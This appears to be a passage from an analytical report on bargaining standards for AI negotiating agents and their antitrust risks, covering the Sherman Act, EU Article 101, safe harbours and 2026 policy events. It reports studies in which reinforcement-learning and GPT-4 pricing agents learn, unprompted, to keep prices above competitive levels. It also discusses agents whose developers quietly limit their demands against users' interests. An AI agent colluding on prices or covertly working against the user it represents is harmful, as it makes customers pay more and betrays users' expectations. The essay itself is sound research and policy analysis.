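Suppose a seller can supply a machine part at a cost of 60 and a buyer values it at 100, so a sale creates a gain of 40. Nobody else makes the part. The seller's agent insists on a price of 90, which would give the seller three quarters of the gain. The buyer's agent won't pay more than 80, which would split the gain evenly, so there is no sale. If both developers had adopted the even split, the agents would have traded at 80 and each side would have gained 20.

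Suppose a second seller can supply the same part at the same cost. Without a standard, the sellers' agents undercut each other until the price is just above 60, and the buyer keeps nearly all the gain. If both sellers' agents follow the even split, each quotes 80, and the buyer pays about 20 more than it would under competition. A buyer that valued the part at 70 would pay 65, or about 5 more, so buyers that value the part more lose more.

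The trouble comes from the disagreement point, because splitting 40 evenly assumes that the buyer goes without the part if the talks fail, when it would go to the other seller. If the first seller has offered 80, the second seller's agent should split only the 20 between that offer and its cost, and offer 70. The first seller's agent then splits the remaining 10 and offers 65, and the offers keep falling towards 60. The same selection rule therefore leads to a cartel's price or a competitive one, depending on whether the agents' shared model includes the buyer's other offers.

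Developers who judged the standard by completed deals wouldn't notice the difference, because every negotiation ends in a deal at 80 and the total gain is still 40. The buyer gets 20 for certain under the standard and about 40 under competition whenever a deal goes through. The buyer is better off with the standard only if more than half of its negotiations would otherwise fail. In most experiments that let current language models exchange offers, they fail to reach a deal much less often than that.

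### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Pricing agents can learn to avoid competition even without a standard. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two simple reinforcement-learning agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92.

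The agents took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on a strategy. By then, their profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three agents and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This is much like the tit-for-tat that helped agents cooperate in Stastny and colleagues' games, except that here cooperation means higher prices for customers.

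Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 agents a similar pricing task for 300 rounds. One version of the instructions told the agents not to undermine profitability, while another reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Although neither version told the agents to collude, prices rose above the competitive level under both and were higher under the first.

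These are simulated markets with few sellers, so they don't show how often collusion happens in practice, but they do show why a high cooperation score can be a bad result. If two sellers play a Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperation" means keeping prices high, and the payoff table doesn't count the harm to customers. The contracts and mediators that raised cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments could help a cartel equally well, as could a shared random signal. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment reportedly used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to win a contract.

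### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market are illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Courts assess most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

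An agreement between the two sellers to split the buyer's gain and ignore each other's offers would probably fall under the outright ban. Agreeing on a formula instead of a number wouldn't exempt it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court included formulas tied to market prices in its definition of price fixing.

Developers would have a better argument where agents can't make a deal without a shared convention. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to treat a college sports association's limits on televised football games as automatically illegal, because teams have to agree on some rules before they can offer a match. But it still struck down the limits after examining their effects.

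Developers would probably do better to show that a bargaining standard makes more deals possible than to argue that hard bargaining is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that courts seem unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

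Section 1 also requires an agreement, and a written standard would count as one. Two developers who read the same research and independently choose Nash's rule don't violate Section 1, even if customers end up paying more. Neither do companies whose pricing agents learn to collude without any contact between the companies.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements, decisions by associations of companies and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. The authorities must prove an agreement's effects unless it counts as a restriction by object, as price fixing does. According to *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, the European Commission's acting competition chief confirmed in March that the Commission can pursue collusion between algorithms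 without proving a formal agreement.

Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. The even split might meet the fair-share condition when there is a single seller, because it gives the buyer half of a gain that would otherwise have been lost, but when two sellers compete it makes the buyer pay more.

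Both legal systems are more lenient towards technical standards. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004, requires courts to judge the development of standards case by case. A standards body that notifies the authorities is also liable for at most the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. But the Act's definition of a standards body excludes the companies that take part in it, and the protection doesn't cover agreements that set or restrain prices.

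Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can obtain the standard on fair terms. Voluntary compliance is a problem for a bargaining standard, which works only when both sides follow it. Developers could leave one another free to drop the standard, but penalties for doing so would weaken their legal position.

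### Where a bargaining standard could break the law

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how US law could apply to safety agreements between AI companies. It analyses price fixing, output restrictions, market allocation and the sharing of sensitive information. It doesn't discuss bargaining standards, but each of these concerns applies to them.

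An output restriction limits what competitors develop or sell. If developers agreed to keep every new agent off the market until it had passed a compatibility test, they would be restricting output. A limit on how hard an agent may bargain is less obviously a restriction, but it stops developers from competing on a quality that customers value. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts a similar case, in which carmakers that had worked together on cleaner emissions technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

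Market allocation could happen if agents applied their rule to the wrong dispute. For example, two sellers' agents competing for the same customer could toss a coin, with the loser withdrawing its offer. The sellers would avoid costly competition, but the customer would lose the benefit of a second bid.

The risk from sharing information is greatest for a common bargaining service. To find a fair price, the service needs each seller's costs and lowest acceptable price, which competitors shouldn't learn from one another. US courts are already considering cases about comparable software. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels gave the software current, non-public data,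 knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed its recommendations. In August 2025, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

Mayer Brown thinks both rulings depend on whether the software pools competitors' confidential data, and concludes that no antitrust theory works against software that keeps each client's data separate. That conclusion seems too reassuring for a bargaining standard. In the example with two sellers, neither agent needs the other's data to quote 80, but if the sellers have agreed to use the rule, that agreement is itself an antitrust problem.

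Developers compete to sell agents, not machine parts, so a court would still have to decide whose agreement it was. The parts sellers might say that they only bought the same product, and the developers might say that they never sold a part. Neither answer would necessarily protect them. The US Department of Justice sued over rental pricing software made by RealPage, and Legal 500 reports that the department has settled with both RealPage and several large landlords.

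Felstead also compares four ways to organise a pause in AI development, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers could adopt a bargaining standard in the same ways:

| Method | Applied to a bargaining standard | Antitrust risk for a pause, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Each developer chooses whether to use a published rule | Low, because there is no agreement |
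| The companies sign a contract | Developers promise one another to use the rule | High, with a danger of the outright ban |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor | One auditor certifies every developer's agents | Intermediate |
| The law requires it | A statute prescribes the rule | None for complying |

The first method suits self-enforcing conventions, such as which signal counts as heads. It is less suitable for limits on agents' demands, because a developer can gain by secretly breaking them. In the 2026 article, Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help prove that the companies had an agreement. Developers of a bargaining standard would face the same dilemma.

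### Safe harbours and the events of 2026

A safe harbour is a category of conduct that the law protects or that the authorities promise not to challenge. In the 2025 paper, Felstead surveys several ways to create one for AI safety. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. It could also copy a 2015 exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models.

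The authorities could act without Congress. In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines that protected most collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%. They withdrew these guidelines in December 2024. Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, but doubts that a market-share limit would help the leading laboratories. A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. Neither guidelines nor letters prevent private lawsuits.

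Most of these reforms would help developers only with the less contentious parts of a bargaining standard. An exemption for safety information could let them tell one another about tests in which their agents deadlocked, but it wouldn't let them agree on who gets the larger share of a sale.

The two agencies began work on new guidelines with a public inquiry on 23 February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wanted the 20% limit restored and case-by-case treatment for safety standards that remain open and non-discriminatory. The Mercatus Center, another research centre, asked for case-by-case treatment of standards, safety testing and interoperability, the category closest to a bargaining standard. The agencies had not published replacement guidelines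 by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central.

The question became more urgent in September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a "narrow waiver" to let competitors hold certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI said it needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that Stanley Woodward, acting head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and that the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

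On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone and object only to a collective decision. Much of their case rests on executives publicly endorsing Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. If a court found such endorsements sufficient evidence of an agreement, developers who publicly welcomed one another's bargaining rules could also be at legal risk.

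Congress has considered a narrower exemption. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill's contents at the start of December. An agreement on how agents divide gains falls outside the subjects the exemption reportedly covers.

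### Who is missing when developers choose

Competition law mainly protects customers, but a bargaining rule can also affect people who aren't buying anything. The rules that economists have proposed count only the payoffs of the parties to the deal. Suppose that Draft B in the contract game also causes 2 units of pollution damage to a neighbouring town. Draft B still gives the two companies a total of 5, compared with 4 for Draft S, so utilitarian agents sign it, and the town is worse off than if they had deadlocked. If the agents also counted the town's loss, the totals would be 3 and 4, and they would sign Draft S.

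Users have a more direct interest, because someone who pays for a negotiating agent probably expects it to get the best available terms and may not know that its developer has agreed to limit its demands. A developer that serves both buyers and sellers must also weigh their interests against each other. According to March 2026 guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, businesses are fully responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, even if another company supplied them. The law firm Mayer Brown expects European antitrust authorities to take a similar approach.

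Smaller developers could struggle with the cost of a standard. If certification costs $1 million a year, a company whose agents conduct 100 million negotiations a year pays one cent per negotiation, while a company with one million pays a dollar. Smaller companies are also less able to afford the legal advice they need to take part, a problem that Just Security, an online journal, notes in security collaboration. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's proposal because a small group of companies with shared commercial interests would write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

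Other countries have a similar complaint. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which compared the proposed slowdown to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A bargaining rule written by American companies would affect people wherever the companies' agents traded. A US antitrust exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission or any other foreign authority, so the companies could comply with US law and still face a case elsewhere.

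### Safeguards and the case for industry-led standards

The companies have good arguments for writing the standard themselves. They know how their agents work, they have to build the standard into them, and they can correct a mistake faster than a legislature can. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. This would be a strong argument for a standard that prevented destructive conflicts between agents, but it hardly applies to how agents divide the gains from ordinary sales.

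*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) collects antitrust experts' views on slowing AI development. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted official guidance. One thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Open participation would reduce that danger if it gave outsiders real influence. Customers and small developers may have a right to attend but lack the money or expertise to follow years of technical meetings. A standards body could pay for their representatives and require their consent to any clause that affects prices.

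Published rules would let users and regulators see what an agent had promised to do. But they would also let each seller predict what its competitors will charge, which makes collusion easier. Developers could publish the formula and test results while keeping individual companies' costs, customers and current offers confidential.

The most useful safeguard is probably to limit the standard's scope. It could exclude any negotiation in which the sellers' agents compete for the same buyer, or at least require agents to count the buyer's other offers as part of the buyer's disagreement point. A standard is easier to justify in the cargo dispute, because the manufacturer and the carrier are settling a claim against each other rather than competing for a customer. Developers might also limit the standard to a fallback for failed negotiations. A court applying the rule of reason can ask whether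 a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit, and a fallback would often be less restrictive than a common rule for dividing every gain.

An auditor could check whether the limit works by running simulated markets with and without the standard and comparing what customers pay. The simulations should also include agents from companies that haven't adopted the standard, to test whether they can still win customers by charging less.
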